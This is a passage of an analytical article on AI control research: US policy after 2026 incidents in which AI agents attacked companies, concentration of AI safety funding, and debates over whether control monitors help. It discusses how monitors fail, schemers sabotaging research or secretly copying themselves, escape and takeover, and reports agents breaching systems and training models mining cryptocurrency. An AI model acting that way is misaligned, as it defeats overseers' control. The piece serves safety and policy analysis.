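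The administration has since renamed the centre again, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term. In November it still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials were now informally answering to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that an official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention. Both sides could be right, since the centre might gain influence over decisions while outsiders lose their only independent view of what it knows.

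Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Even if it had the authority and a director, it would struggle to inspect several companies as Rein and Kaufman inspected one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an independent body run by the industry, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could probably pay for good inspectors, but the companies it inspected would have a lot of influence over how it worked.

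Britain also dropped the word "safety" in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. But the institute went on to fund control research and set up its own Control Red Team. Names and official remits are therefore a poor guide to what an institute will do. Its staff, money and access to companies are a better guide, and the American centre is much weaker on all three.

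A government that dislikes regulation can still act forcefully against a developer. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, citing national security, until Lutnick said the company had addressed the government's concerns. A developer will work hard to avoid being blocked, but that means satisfying one official, whose concerns may have little to do with what the developer's agents are doing inside the company.

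State laws also may not last. According to CSIS, the federal government's stated goal is a national framework that would override them and lower the cost of compliance. If Congress passed a weak framework, the quarterly reports on internal use and the Illinois audits could both disappear.

### Have the incidents of 2026 worked as warning shots?

Many people who think political will is too low expect an accident to raise it. Aviation and nuclear power got much of their safety regulation that way. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests, were a reasonable way to check that prediction.

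Washington did respond. The White House Accord came about eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and on 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the force as a response to mounting pressure from lawmakers and even AI executives. The force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do, including about how companies report breaches. Its recommendations on reporting could matter a good deal for control, since outsiders learned about several of the 2026 incidents weeks or months late.

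None of this is binding yet. Congress still had no broad law on AI when WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported Clayton's appointment, and Clayton opposes a pause because other countries would keep going. His predecessor, David Sacks, is more open to slowing down, but he told the companies' leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", which leaves each company to solve a collective problem alone. The Illinois law wasn't a response to the attack, because METR's guide already covered it on 28 July, eight days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which is too soon for a legislature to have reacted.

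Public opinion seems favourable, but the head of CeSIA notes that few people name AI when asked what worries them most. People often express concern when a pollster asks about AI specifically. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety more important than having frontier models. The same article reports that 73% said they would resist a data centre in their neighbourhood, but the protests of 2026 were mostly about electricity bills and noise. A company can satisfy those protesters without changing how it monitors its AI. For example, at the lunch where the executives signed the accord, Trump suggested that data-centre owners contribute to local schools.

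The head of CeSIA had predicted something like this before most of the incidents became public. Borrowing from the activist Holly Elmore, he argues that an event changes people's minds only if they already believed it would be a sign of danger, can recognise it quickly, and can see an obvious next step. He found that Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments earlier in the year, helped him get officials interested in cybersecurity, but that most of them took their interest no further.

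The summer's attacks were easy to recognise, but they looked like hacking, and the obvious response to hacking is better security, which does help with control. However, the accord reportedly asks companies to monitor alignment as well as the usual cyber and biological threats, so people may have learned a little more from the attacks than he feared. A better test will come in early 2027, when the task force's 120 days run out and the government has to decide whether companies must report what their agents do in private.

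## How does dependence on a few funders shape the work?

The people who might persuade the government to demand such reports mostly depend on the same few donors as the researchers who build and test control measures. Sound research can therefore stop because a donor loses interest, or researchers can miss the important problem because nobody wants to offend a donor.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main donors gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they will give in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. It mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

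| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| Six smaller funders | about $32M | about $93M |

These rows add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to 54%, even though its giving more than doubles.

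The totals are rough. The $409 million is the sum of the grants on two Coefficient Giving funds' public lists, which leave out some grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures are commitments, and some of the largest cover two or three years, so recipients can't spend all the money in 2026.

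The evidence for the next two rows is weaker. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and cybersecurity, but it had not published a list of the grants by 1 November. Longview mostly advises other donors on where to give, and its $200 million figure was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. An earlier edition of the bulletin estimated about $350 million by doubling six months of growth in Longview's running total.

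Some money also appears twice in the table. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants and is one of the six smaller funders. SFF's money used to come only from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. He also helps fund Lightcone Commons. Both SFF and Lightcone Commons let outside evaluators recommend grants, so more people's judgement now guides his giving. But if he lost his fortune or his interest in AI safety, the amounts in several rows of the table would fall together.

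### Who pays for control research?

Nobody publishes a figure for total funding of AI control research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) comes closest to a census of the field. It used only public information, and Coefficient Giving paid for it. Its entry on control lists 22 papers and between 5 and 50 full-time researchers, but leaves the funders field blank.

Redwood Research's finances show this dependence more clearly. The table lists the grants Open Philanthropy announced alongside the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

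| Year | Open Philanthropy grants | Redwood's revenue | Redwood's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.4M | $13.9M | $2.3M |
| 2022 | $10.7M, over 18 months | $12.0M | $12.8M |
| 2023 | $5.3M | $10.0M | $12.6M |
| 2024 | none announced | $22,060 | $2.9M |

Grants and revenue don't always fall in the same year, but over the first three years Open Philanthropy's grants came to about 72% of the contributions Redwood received.

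Redwood's filings show that its contributions fell to $9,659 in 2024, but they don't show that a funder abandoned it. Redwood had received several years' money at once in 2021, and it ended 2024 with $6.5 million, enough for about two more years at that year's rate of spending. Its spending also fell, but some of that spending may have moved to Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups. Redwood's 2022 filing lists a head of operations for Constellation, and Open Philanthropy later gave Constellation its own $3 million grant. Redwood's wage bill also fell by more than three-quarters, however, so its research staff probably shrank too.

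Redwood published the founding statement of the control agenda in January 2024, at the start of that lean year. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Per year, that is about 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024.

FAR.AI, which ran the 2026 control conference with Redwood, may depend mostly on one funder despite appearing more diversified. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, names five principal supporters. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a single grant of $28.7 million over three years from Coefficient Giving. If the announcement counts that grant in full, one of the five may have supplied more than 90% of the money. A long list of supporters is therefore poor evidence that an organisation could survive losing one of them.

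Governments also pay for control research. The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had grown to £27 million by February 2026 and was funding 60 projects in alignment and control. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so some of what looks like government money comes from developers. Manifund could find no breakdown of who gave how much. In the United States, two federal science agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for work on control and related subjects.

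### What happens when a funder changes its mind?

A dominant funder can end a programme by not renewing its grant. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, a final $1.87 million to cover about one year of operations, according to its *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant* (2023). The center survived, and in 2026 SFF named the center among the organisations it consults about grants. A year's notice is a decent way for a funder to leave, but it helps an established group more than a new one.

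The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, announced in August 2026 that it was closing. It had made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. BlueDot has since made more than 1,200 small grants, so beginners have somewhere else to apply. But BlueDot's largest known grant came from Coefficient Giving, so it adds less independence than it seems to.

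A funder can also withdraw a single grant for reasons unrelated to the research. In October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation for one researcher because it objected to his public statements, and its donors refused to pay the rest of the grant.

Rapid growth makes an organisation more exposed to a funder changing its mind. If Redwood hired enough people to spend $35 million a year and Coefficient Giving then stopped funding it, replacing that money would take more than half of what SFF's main 2026 round recommended for 115 grants. Faster decisions also concentrate responsibility, because a typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An applicant may benefit greatly from an answer in 12 days, as one mathematician recently did, but a well-placed sceptic has less chance to catch a mistake.

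### Do applicants work on what the funder likes?

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for technical projects. It listed 21 research areas and starred eight favourites, including control evaluations. It said it would set a high bar for more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and it encouraged anyone with a choice to avoid these three areas.

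Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and that it wasn't a ranking of the most important research. A funder probably shouldn't pay for a proposal it can't judge. But if most of the field's money comes from one place, the whole field can end up neglecting areas that a few evaluators don't know.

For control, this could favour experiments that end in a paper over work that gets a monitor running. Open Philanthropy's call for machine-learning research favoured testing safeguards, especially methods such as having AI systems debate each other. None of its 21 areas concerned why a developer might leave a working safeguard switched off. This omission is understandable, because Open Philanthropy had a separate call for governance. But a project about adoption needs both engineers and people who understand companies, so it fits neither call neatly.

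It is hard to tell how many applicants change their plans to please a funder, because nobody sees the proposals they would otherwise have written. An adviser to wealthy donors recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He sells advice on giving elsewhere, so he has a reason to notice this, but the behaviour he describes is what one would expect. Coefficient Giving is proud that it encouraged grantees to bring it bigger plans. This may be excellent advice, but it means a funder's opinion has influenced how large those grantees try to become.

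### Does needing access make researchers less critical?

A grant can pay for ordinary use of a developer's released models, but researchers need the developer's permission to see its internal monitoring. Those who hope to return may be reluctant to embarrass the company.

The best evidence against the worry that dependence on a few funders shapes the work is that Rein and Kaufman published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But one such report doesn't show what happens in general, because a company can choose evaluators it expects to be fair, and evaluators it never invites have no findings to publish.

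The evidence of softening is clearer among people who need officials' goodwill. The head of CeSIA, the French think tank, describes a joint submission that about ten organisations prepared for an international consultation. Most of them had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, but the final text named no specific risk, because its drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the rest. He hesitated for two weeks before declining to sign. He also admits that CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional.

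Control researchers face a temptation to tailor their work to a developer whose systems they hope to study again. They may never change a finding, but it would be easier to choose a convenient question, such as how many attacks a monitor catches, over an awkward one, such as why a manager ignored its alerts. Readers could not detect that choice from the published paper.

SFF is trying a different source of scrutiny. It has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading developers inspect each other under independent supervision. The inspections would target risks such as AI agents escaping from closed test environments. Developers depend less on each other's goodwill than a small nonprofit depends on theirs. But they have commercial reasons to exaggerate a rival's faults, or to go easy on a rival that will inspect them next, so the supervisor would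 be very important.

### Can AI companies' wealth pay for independent assessment?

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience team, which will fund work on the safety of AI models. If the foundation funds a group that assesses OpenAI, a damaging assessment could reduce the value of its stake. Outsiders can't yet judge whether the foundation will fund critics, because it hasn't published its grants or opened a way to apply.

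In Anthropic's case, the money would come more from its staff than from the company. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026. The same donor adviser thinks the coming windfall from AI companies could exceed $37 billion, about 20 times the 2026 total in Manifund's table. Much of it would go to other causes, such as global health, and nobody knows how much will arrive or when. But even a small part could make Anthropic's founders and employees the main funders of the groups that assess Anthropic.

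One critic of this arrangement compares it to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. Donors can influence the work without threatening anyone. Donors who know each other, read the same things and own the same shares will tend to like similar organisations, and organisations that want Anthropic to slow down or stop may be short of money as a result.

Pledged shares create a less obvious conflict. Suppose a founder owns $100 million of shares and has promised 80% of them to charity, and an evaluator publishes a report that cuts the share price by 5%. The founder loses $1 million, but the charities lose $4 million. If the evaluator expects to be one of those charities, it has reduced its own future budget. A donor can largely remove this conflict by selling the shares and donating the cash before the evaluator begins work.

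There are good reasons to take money from people who have worked at frontier AI companies. They know which safeguards their company lacks and can recognise a proposal that would never work there. Many joined because they were worried about the risks, and among thousands of employees, some will probably fund the company's critics. Refusing all such money could leave control research with less funding and make it less practical.

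Some safeguards exist too. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that when it invests in an AI company, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants stay independent of the company's value. Donors can also give through a fund that chooses the recipients.

But the donors' knowledge doesn't make it easier for a recipient to publish bad news about them. Coefficient Giving's rule applies to shares it acquires by investing, while the new money would come from donors who already own shares. Coefficient Giving is also expanding its advice to major donors and planning for a wave of new philanthropy. A fund that hopes to attract donations from Anthropic's staff has some reason not to upset them, even if it holds no shares.

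People also move between these institutions. ProPublica lists Holden Karnofsky on Redwood's board until November 2023. He had helped build Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, and he later led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy. Such moves make it harder to find a reviewer with no ties to the people under review, though they are common in a small field and don't show that anyone's judgement suffered.

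The critic proposes ways to check for capture within five years, without claiming that it has already happened. If the worry is right, money from Anthropic shares should grow to more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on developers should grow more slowly than the rest. The second test is more informative, because Anthropic's staff could supply most of the money without doing much harm if their critics kept getting a fair share.

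### Would a second large funder help?

The donor adviser would rather have two Coefficient Givings than one twice the size. A second funder could rescue good projects that the first misjudged, and organisations would have somewhere to go if one of them left or got into a scandal. The risk is that a bad project also gets a second chance. If n funders decide independently, and each approves a given project with probability p, the chance that at least one approves it is

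1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each funder independently approves a certain good project half the time and a certain harmful one 10% of the time. With two funders, the good project's chance of getting money from at least one rises to 75%, and the harmful one's to 19%. With fifteen, the good project is almost sure to get money, but the harmful one also gets it about 79% of the time. Adding a second funder is therefore worthwhile where a bad grant mostly wastes money, but less so where a single project can do lasting damage. Funders can reduce the danger by sharing their assessments, though this makes them less independent.

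Experienced grantmakers are also scarce. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million it expects to commit this year. A new foundation would probably hire some of these people, which would spread decisions more widely but might not add much capacity or many new opinions.

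People disagree about how much experience grantmaking needs. In a discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF said he could immediately name five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could each use another $10 million. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because they know of a few good projects that a large foundation would miss.

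SFF's 2026 round shows that part-time evaluators can guide a lot of money but still need competent administrative support. Twelve of them guided $63 million, more than twice the upper end of what SFF had expected to give. The head of the company that ran the round admitted that its process caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications they had recommended never went through.

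It is harder to find a second funder of similar size that is independent of AI companies. According to the adviser, only the co-founders of AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation and the trust that helps to govern Anthropic could match Tuna and Moskovitz. A control researcher who wants to stop relying on Coefficient Giving's taste might therefore have to rely on OpenAI's or Anthropic's success. Several mid-sized funders with different sources of wealth would be safer, even if less efficient. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, launched one such funder in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years.

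### Do funders neglect advocacy?

If developers' willingness to use control techniques is scarcer than the techniques themselves, one might expect donors to spend more on persuasion. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. The group had struggled to find funding, so it had a reason to want the figures to show a shortage of advocates, and deciding who counts as an advocate takes some judgement.

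The head of CeSIA wants at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. Reaching equality without cutting research would take about 147 more advocates. He thinks funders prefer research because a failed project usually just wastes effort, whereas failed advocacy can make things worse. He also thinks they are wrong to refuse to fund a second group to make the same argument, because officials often need to hear it from several people. To illustrate the competition advocates face, he cites a count of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

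His evidence on persuasion supports his argument less well. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He may be right to conclude that advocates must repeat themselves, but a funder could also conclude that each advocate will achieve very little.

The evidence that funders neglect advocacy is mixed. US law limits how much charities can lobby, which may explain some of the imbalance. Tallinn's stated priorities for SFF include liability laws, speed limits for AI development and off-switches, which a donor afraid of politics would be unlikely to choose. Coefficient Giving recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. One of its grantmakers has also argued that many people about to join research groups such as Redwood would do more good by helping to bring others into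 the field.

Funders also can't tell from the ratio of researchers to advocates where the next dollar would do the most for control. Someone who spends six months getting a reluctant engineering team to switch on a monitor isn't producing new research or lobbying a government, so a funder who moved money between research and advocacy could still leave that work unfunded.

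## Could control research do harm or displace better work even if it succeeds?

Some alignment researchers think many of the people and much of the money going into control would do more good elsewhere, even if every developer adopted control measures. John Wentworth made this argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He points out that control deals only with intentional scheming, and only by the first AI systems useful enough to transform research. He expects most of the danger to come later, from far more capable systems. Control researchers hope the early systems will work out how to align the later ones, but Wentworth thinks the early systems will mostly produce "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.

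Managers could trust an AI's alignment research, even if it were slop, because the AI had just solved a famous problem in physics. When a commenter suggested that a company would notice its AI producing slop, Wentworth replied that the same systems would be making real breakthroughs in fields where people can check the answers. AI is already most impressive in mathematics and programming competitions, which are easy to mark. Training rewards whatever the evaluators like, so where they can't tell good work from bad, a system learns to produce work that appeals to them.

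### How could a company fail with every monitor working?

No AI system schemes in Wentworth's main story, so a perfect control team would have nothing to report. In three of his variants, the company itself is the problem:

- It never asks its alignment team to use the early AI on the dangers of the later one, or it has no such team.
- Its leaders do ask, but they mainly want the team to "safetywash" the project, which means making it look safe without having a say in how the company builds it.
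- Its leaders ask in good faith, but large organisations are hard to steer, and what gets built is a dumbed-down version of the team's solution that doesn't work.

As an example of dilution, suppose the alignment team says that the next system must pass six checks and be retrained if it fails any of them. Other teams are busy, so they drop the two slowest checks, and the retraining rule becomes a discussion item at a weekly meeting. Everyone involved can still say fairly honestly that the company followed the alignment team's plan.

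Control could even give reassurance to leaders who want it. In another of Wentworth's variants, someone examines the early AI and concludes that it isn't scheming. Even if that's true, the AI's alignment research may be wrong, and a manager in a hurry could easily confuse an AI that isn't scheming with one whose research is right.

One commenter objected that careless leaders and clumsy organisations would ruin alignment research just as much as control research, so they are no reason to prefer alignment. Wentworth replied that good technical understanding makes organisations behave better. In a mature field such as electrical engineering, leaders can use the knowledge, regulators can base rules on it, and mediocre researchers can work without fooling themselves. The commenter didn't think this answered the point about leaders.

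Wentworth's reply is convincing about dilution, because people who understand why a step was there can see when it is missing. It is much weaker about safetywashing, because people can understand a risk and still disguise it. The directors of the haulage company could know exactly how long a driver can safely stay awake and still hire a consultant to approve unsafe rosters.

Control may also suffer less from this problem than alignment does. Mark Xu (2024) argues in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* that a good control proposal comes with a case that established security professionals might find convincing. He thinks alignment has no comparable profession to vouch for it, so a company could more easily substitute a weaker version without anyone respected objecting.

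### The debate that Shlegeris and Wentworth didn't have

Shlegeris called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of the main limitations of control, but found it very unconvincing as an argument for giving control less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks stopping early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research is robustly good, and that sceptics who want to ignore this danger bear some of the burden of proof. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, though he admits the field has mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes. He hadn't published a detailed estimate of how much control matters, partly because that would require forecasting how the development of powerful AI will go.

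About eight months later, Wentworth explained that he hadn't answered because he thought Shlegeris had accepted the limitations and then said only that scheming seemed important anyway. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth said "we haven't had that debate", and that this was fine because not every debate is worth having.

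Wentworth and Shlegeris recommend very different uses of a career, and they disagree partly about something observable. Wentworth is optimistic partly because simply reading an AI's written reasoning might continue to work well enough. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he would be much less enthusiastic about control if capable systems had to keep reasoning in plain language. So if AI systems automate research while developers can still read their reasoning, Shlegeris should move towards Wentworth's view. OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models improve supports Shlegeris's current view instead.

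### A model with two stages

A commenter put numbers on Wentworth's argument. Humanity has to survive an early stage, in which scheming is the danger, and then a later stage with much more powerful AI:

chance of survival = (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

The commenter set the early risk at 10% and the later risk at 99%. They assumed that spending a billion dollars on control would halve the early risk, while spending a billion on alignment would cut the later risk to 98%. Each change roughly doubles the odds of surviving its stage. The table adds a less pessimistic case, with a later risk of 30%.

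| | Later risk 99% | Later risk 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 0.9% | 63% |
| Control halves the early risk | 0.95% | 66.5% |
| Alignment cuts the later risk by 1 point | 1.8% | 63.9% |
| Alignment doubles the odds of surviving the later stage | 1.8% | 74.1% |

If the later risk is 99%, alignment gains 18 times as much as control. The commenter still concluded that the world should spend billions on both, because even the smaller gain would be worth the money. That is fair if there is plenty of money, but a researcher with one career has to choose between them, and these numbers support Wentworth's position.

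When the later risk falls from 30% to 29% instead, control gains 3.5 points and alignment only 0.9. The ranking reverses partly because the future looks safer and partly because alignment research achieves less. A billion dollars of it doubled the odds of surviving the later stage in the pessimistic case but improves them by only about 5% here. If it still doubled them, alignment would gain much more than control, as the last row shows.

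The better investment is the one that raises the chance of surviving its stage by the larger proportion. Control raises that chance from 90% to 95%, or by about 5.6%. If the later risk is 30%, alignment research would have to cut it by 3.9 percentage points to match control. Someone can therefore favour control without being very optimistic about the later stage, as long as they think alignment research makes slow progress for the money. Xu's case for control depends heavily on this difference in tractability. He considers control much more tractable because people have long experience of guarding secrets against insiders, and because researchers can test a safeguard without first settling what deception is.

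The model also treats the two stages as independent, though neither side believes they are. Control also lowers the later risk if controlled AI systems do good alignment research, but raises that risk if it makes people complacent. When the later risk is 30%, an increase of just 3.7 percentage points would cancel the gain from halving the early risk. When it is 99%, an increase of about 0.05 points would be enough.

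### How much of the field should work on control?

Xu guessed that the best split among the people reading his post was close to half on control and half on alignment. He told alignment researchers there was about a 45% chance they would do more good by switching to control. Shlegeris's figure for control's share is at least a fifth, and Wentworth's argument implies a small share.

Jan Leike, who left OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, takes a position between them in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, though he gives no figure. He considers monitors a cheap extra safeguard with basically no downside, but he wouldn't rely on them to make an insufficiently aligned model safe to use, and he thinks researchers should solve alignment itself.

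*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety that year. Half of them would be 300 people, and a fifth, Shlegeris's minimum, would be 120. Arb Research's survey of the same year put the number of full-time control researchers at 5 to 50, or about 1% to 8% of the field. Even 50 is less than half of Shlegeris's minimum, so control can't have displaced much alignment work by then. These figures may miss company staff who run monitors, and the boundary between control and alignment is blurred because, as Xu points out, work such as interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) helps with both.

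Displacement could become a bigger problem as funding grows. Open Philanthropy starred control evaluations in its 2025 call for proposals, but it also listed new approaches to aligning superintelligence, which is close to the work Wentworth thinks matters most.

Control researchers can also neglect better work within their own field. *The Changing North Star of AI Control*, a post from April 2026, followed three months of work on combining safeguards to get a better tradeoff between safety and usefulness. Its author came to worry that researchers could publish better numbers on this tradeoff without catching a real schemer any faster. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction in December 2025 after reaching a similar conclusion about one of its own measures. The post suggests shortening the time a dangerous model keeps running and paying more attention to training. It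 cites an incident reported by Alibaba, in which models in training got around security rules and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency.

### Could control prevent a useful warning?

Jan Kulveit's *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) argues that control may prevent the small disasters that would have made people act. Kulveit says control doesn't matter much if alignment goes well. If alignment goes badly, he argues, control mostly stops AI systems that the rest of the world would have stopped anyway, because governments and other institutions already resist a takeover by any single agent. But the world would have stopped them in public, after a moderate amount of damage. When a company stops one privately, he expects a vague statement that "our safety systems performed as designed".

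He compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the one that comes every fifty. People feel safe and build closer to the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

Greenblatt asked him to name an event that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response, and that carried little risk of takeover. Greenblatt's own best example was a weak AI system that escapes and causes obvious damage but has almost no chance of success. He thought this unlikely, because a competent schemer would wait until it was stronger. If the system instead sabotaged research or secretly ran copies of itself inside the company, nobody outside would notice. Without control, the company would be less likely to catch it, and so more likely to learn nothing.

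Kulveit distrusts arguments that depend on listing the ways things could go wrong. He expects accidents of every size, and he thinks even quite capable systems will make mistakes when they try to hide. He doubts that a company would shut down after catching a model doing this.

The incidents of 2026 support Kulveit on one point, since AI agents caused public accidents well before they could threaten a takeover. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a place where the company's monitoring was incomplete, and by November OpenAI said it was monitoring far more of its internal use. That is roughly the sequence Kulveit has in mind, whatever governments eventually do. But those agents don't seem to have been scheming, and Greenblatt's argument is about systems that choose when to act.

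Leaving people unprotected so that they will learn something is also hard to defend. One commenter called it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen, and compared it to refusing to build a dam to protect existing houses on a river because of what other people might build there later. Kulveit replied that he wasn't asking anyone to create warning shots. Greenblatt suggested that Kulveit's reasoning would even justify letting anyone download an AI system capable of automating research, since the resulting havoc would be a much stronger warning.

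The strongest part of Kulveit's argument is about secrecy, which can be remedied without reducing control. If outsiders learn about every serious attempt a company catches, they get much of the warning without the damage. California already requires developers to tell the state when a model deceptively subverts their controls. A confidential report won't frighten the public as a disaster would, but it might be enough for officials who are already looking for evidence.

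### Could control speed up the race?

Wei Dai, replying to Xu, argued that better control makes AI more economically useful, which speeds up the race and makes a pause harder. He also thought companies would use controlled AI systems to control more powerful ones, and that each round would be more fragile than the last. Another critic in the same discussion said people who start thinking about control mostly come up with new commercial applications for AI.

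Anthropic's auto mode is a small example of this. It is partly a safeguard, and it also lets Claude Code do more work without a person watching.

In the discussion of Xu's post, one person replied to Dai that extra control research is unlikely to be very useful commercially. For the harm to outweigh the benefit, the research would have to bring forward powerful AI by a lot, perhaps six months out of five years. People who work on control instead of building more capable models also slow the race a little. The person acknowledged, however, that if AI systems were scheming so clearly that nobody could get useful work out of them, control would make companies use them more.

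A related objection in the replies to Wentworth's post concerns the gap between alignment research and the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose people need 20 more years to solve alignment and 10 to build superintelligence. If AI makes all research ten times faster, alignment takes two years and superintelligence takes one, so alignment still comes too late. (The numbers are invented.)

But a schemer might not slow both kinds of research equally. One commenter suggested that poor work is easier to spot in capabilities research, because it has clearer measures of success. If the schemer could do full damage only to alignment research, so that AI sped it up four times instead of ten, alignment would take five years. Control could bring that back to two, cutting the delay after superintelligence from four years to one. That is a big improvement but not enough by itself.

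Some critics therefore want control researchers to work openly towards a pause as well. Shlegeris replied that control isn't a complete plan and isn't presented as one. In its founding statement, as quoted in the replies to *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Redwood also advises companies to be very wary of building wildly superintelligent AI, so a company that adopted only the safeguards would not be following all of Redwood's advice.

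### Could control make a suspect model look safe?

A company that suspects its model of scheming could cite its monitors to justify releasing the model anyway. Whether control does harm in that case depends on what the company would have done without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model without control carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. The company releases it with safeguards that it believes cut the risk to 1%, but they only cut it to 5%. If the company would have released the model anyway, control has halved the risk. If it would have kept the model switched off, control has added 5 percentage points. On average, control reduces the risk only if there was more than a 50% chance that the company would have released the model without it. If the safeguards had worked as well as the company believed, any chance above 10% would have been enough.

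Shlegeris expects hurried companies to use models they suspect, which makes control look good on this test. The reply to Dai also assumes that companies would go ahead anyway, since control might become an excuse for building more powerful models, but without it they would find another. This is probably right about the careless companies that control researchers worry about most, but it is less convincing about a cautious company with a nervous board, which might have stopped.

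Leike's doubts are about the estimate of how much the safeguards reduce the risk. People acting as the attacker may not think of every strategy, or may fail to get the model to try its hardest, so a monitor can pass their tests without adding much safety. He also notes that monitors could help a company comply with its safety framework. The company could then get full credit for a safeguard whose value nobody knows.

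The reply to Dai suggests that researchers should therefore focus on better ways of evaluating control rather than on more techniques, so that failures are obvious and outsiders can publicly criticize a company that ignores them. Better evaluation would also help with the problem in Kulveit's dam analogy, because engineers who know which floods a dam can hold back can tell people where not to build.

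### Is it wrong to control an AI that might have feelings?

One of Wentworth's supporters called surveilling huge numbers of misaligned AI systems and forcing them to work "a potential moral horror". He would in principle accept some of this to prevent extinction, but not for a plan he expected to fail.

Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that control harms a badly misaligned system only by preventing it from taking over. If all it wanted was to take over, he argued, it would rather exist with a 0.1% chance of success than not exist, so it would have agreed to being created and controlled. He would be more comfortable if companies also offered AI systems a deal. For example, a company could promise them 2% of its shares for two years of honest work, to be paid once the company was confident that they would respect other people's property.

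Shlegeris's argument works best for the AI systems that deserve the least sympathy. Control researchers assume the worst about every system, so a harmless one would get the same treatment without having accepted it in return for a chance at takeover. A system could also have a miserable existence for reasons unrelated to its ambitions. Shlegeris acknowledged that developers were acting very recklessly about AI welfare and probably wouldn't behave responsibly. He estimated that the moral harm of creating AI systems in the early period of rapid progress was "probably less than 100 times worse than factory farming", which could still be terrible.

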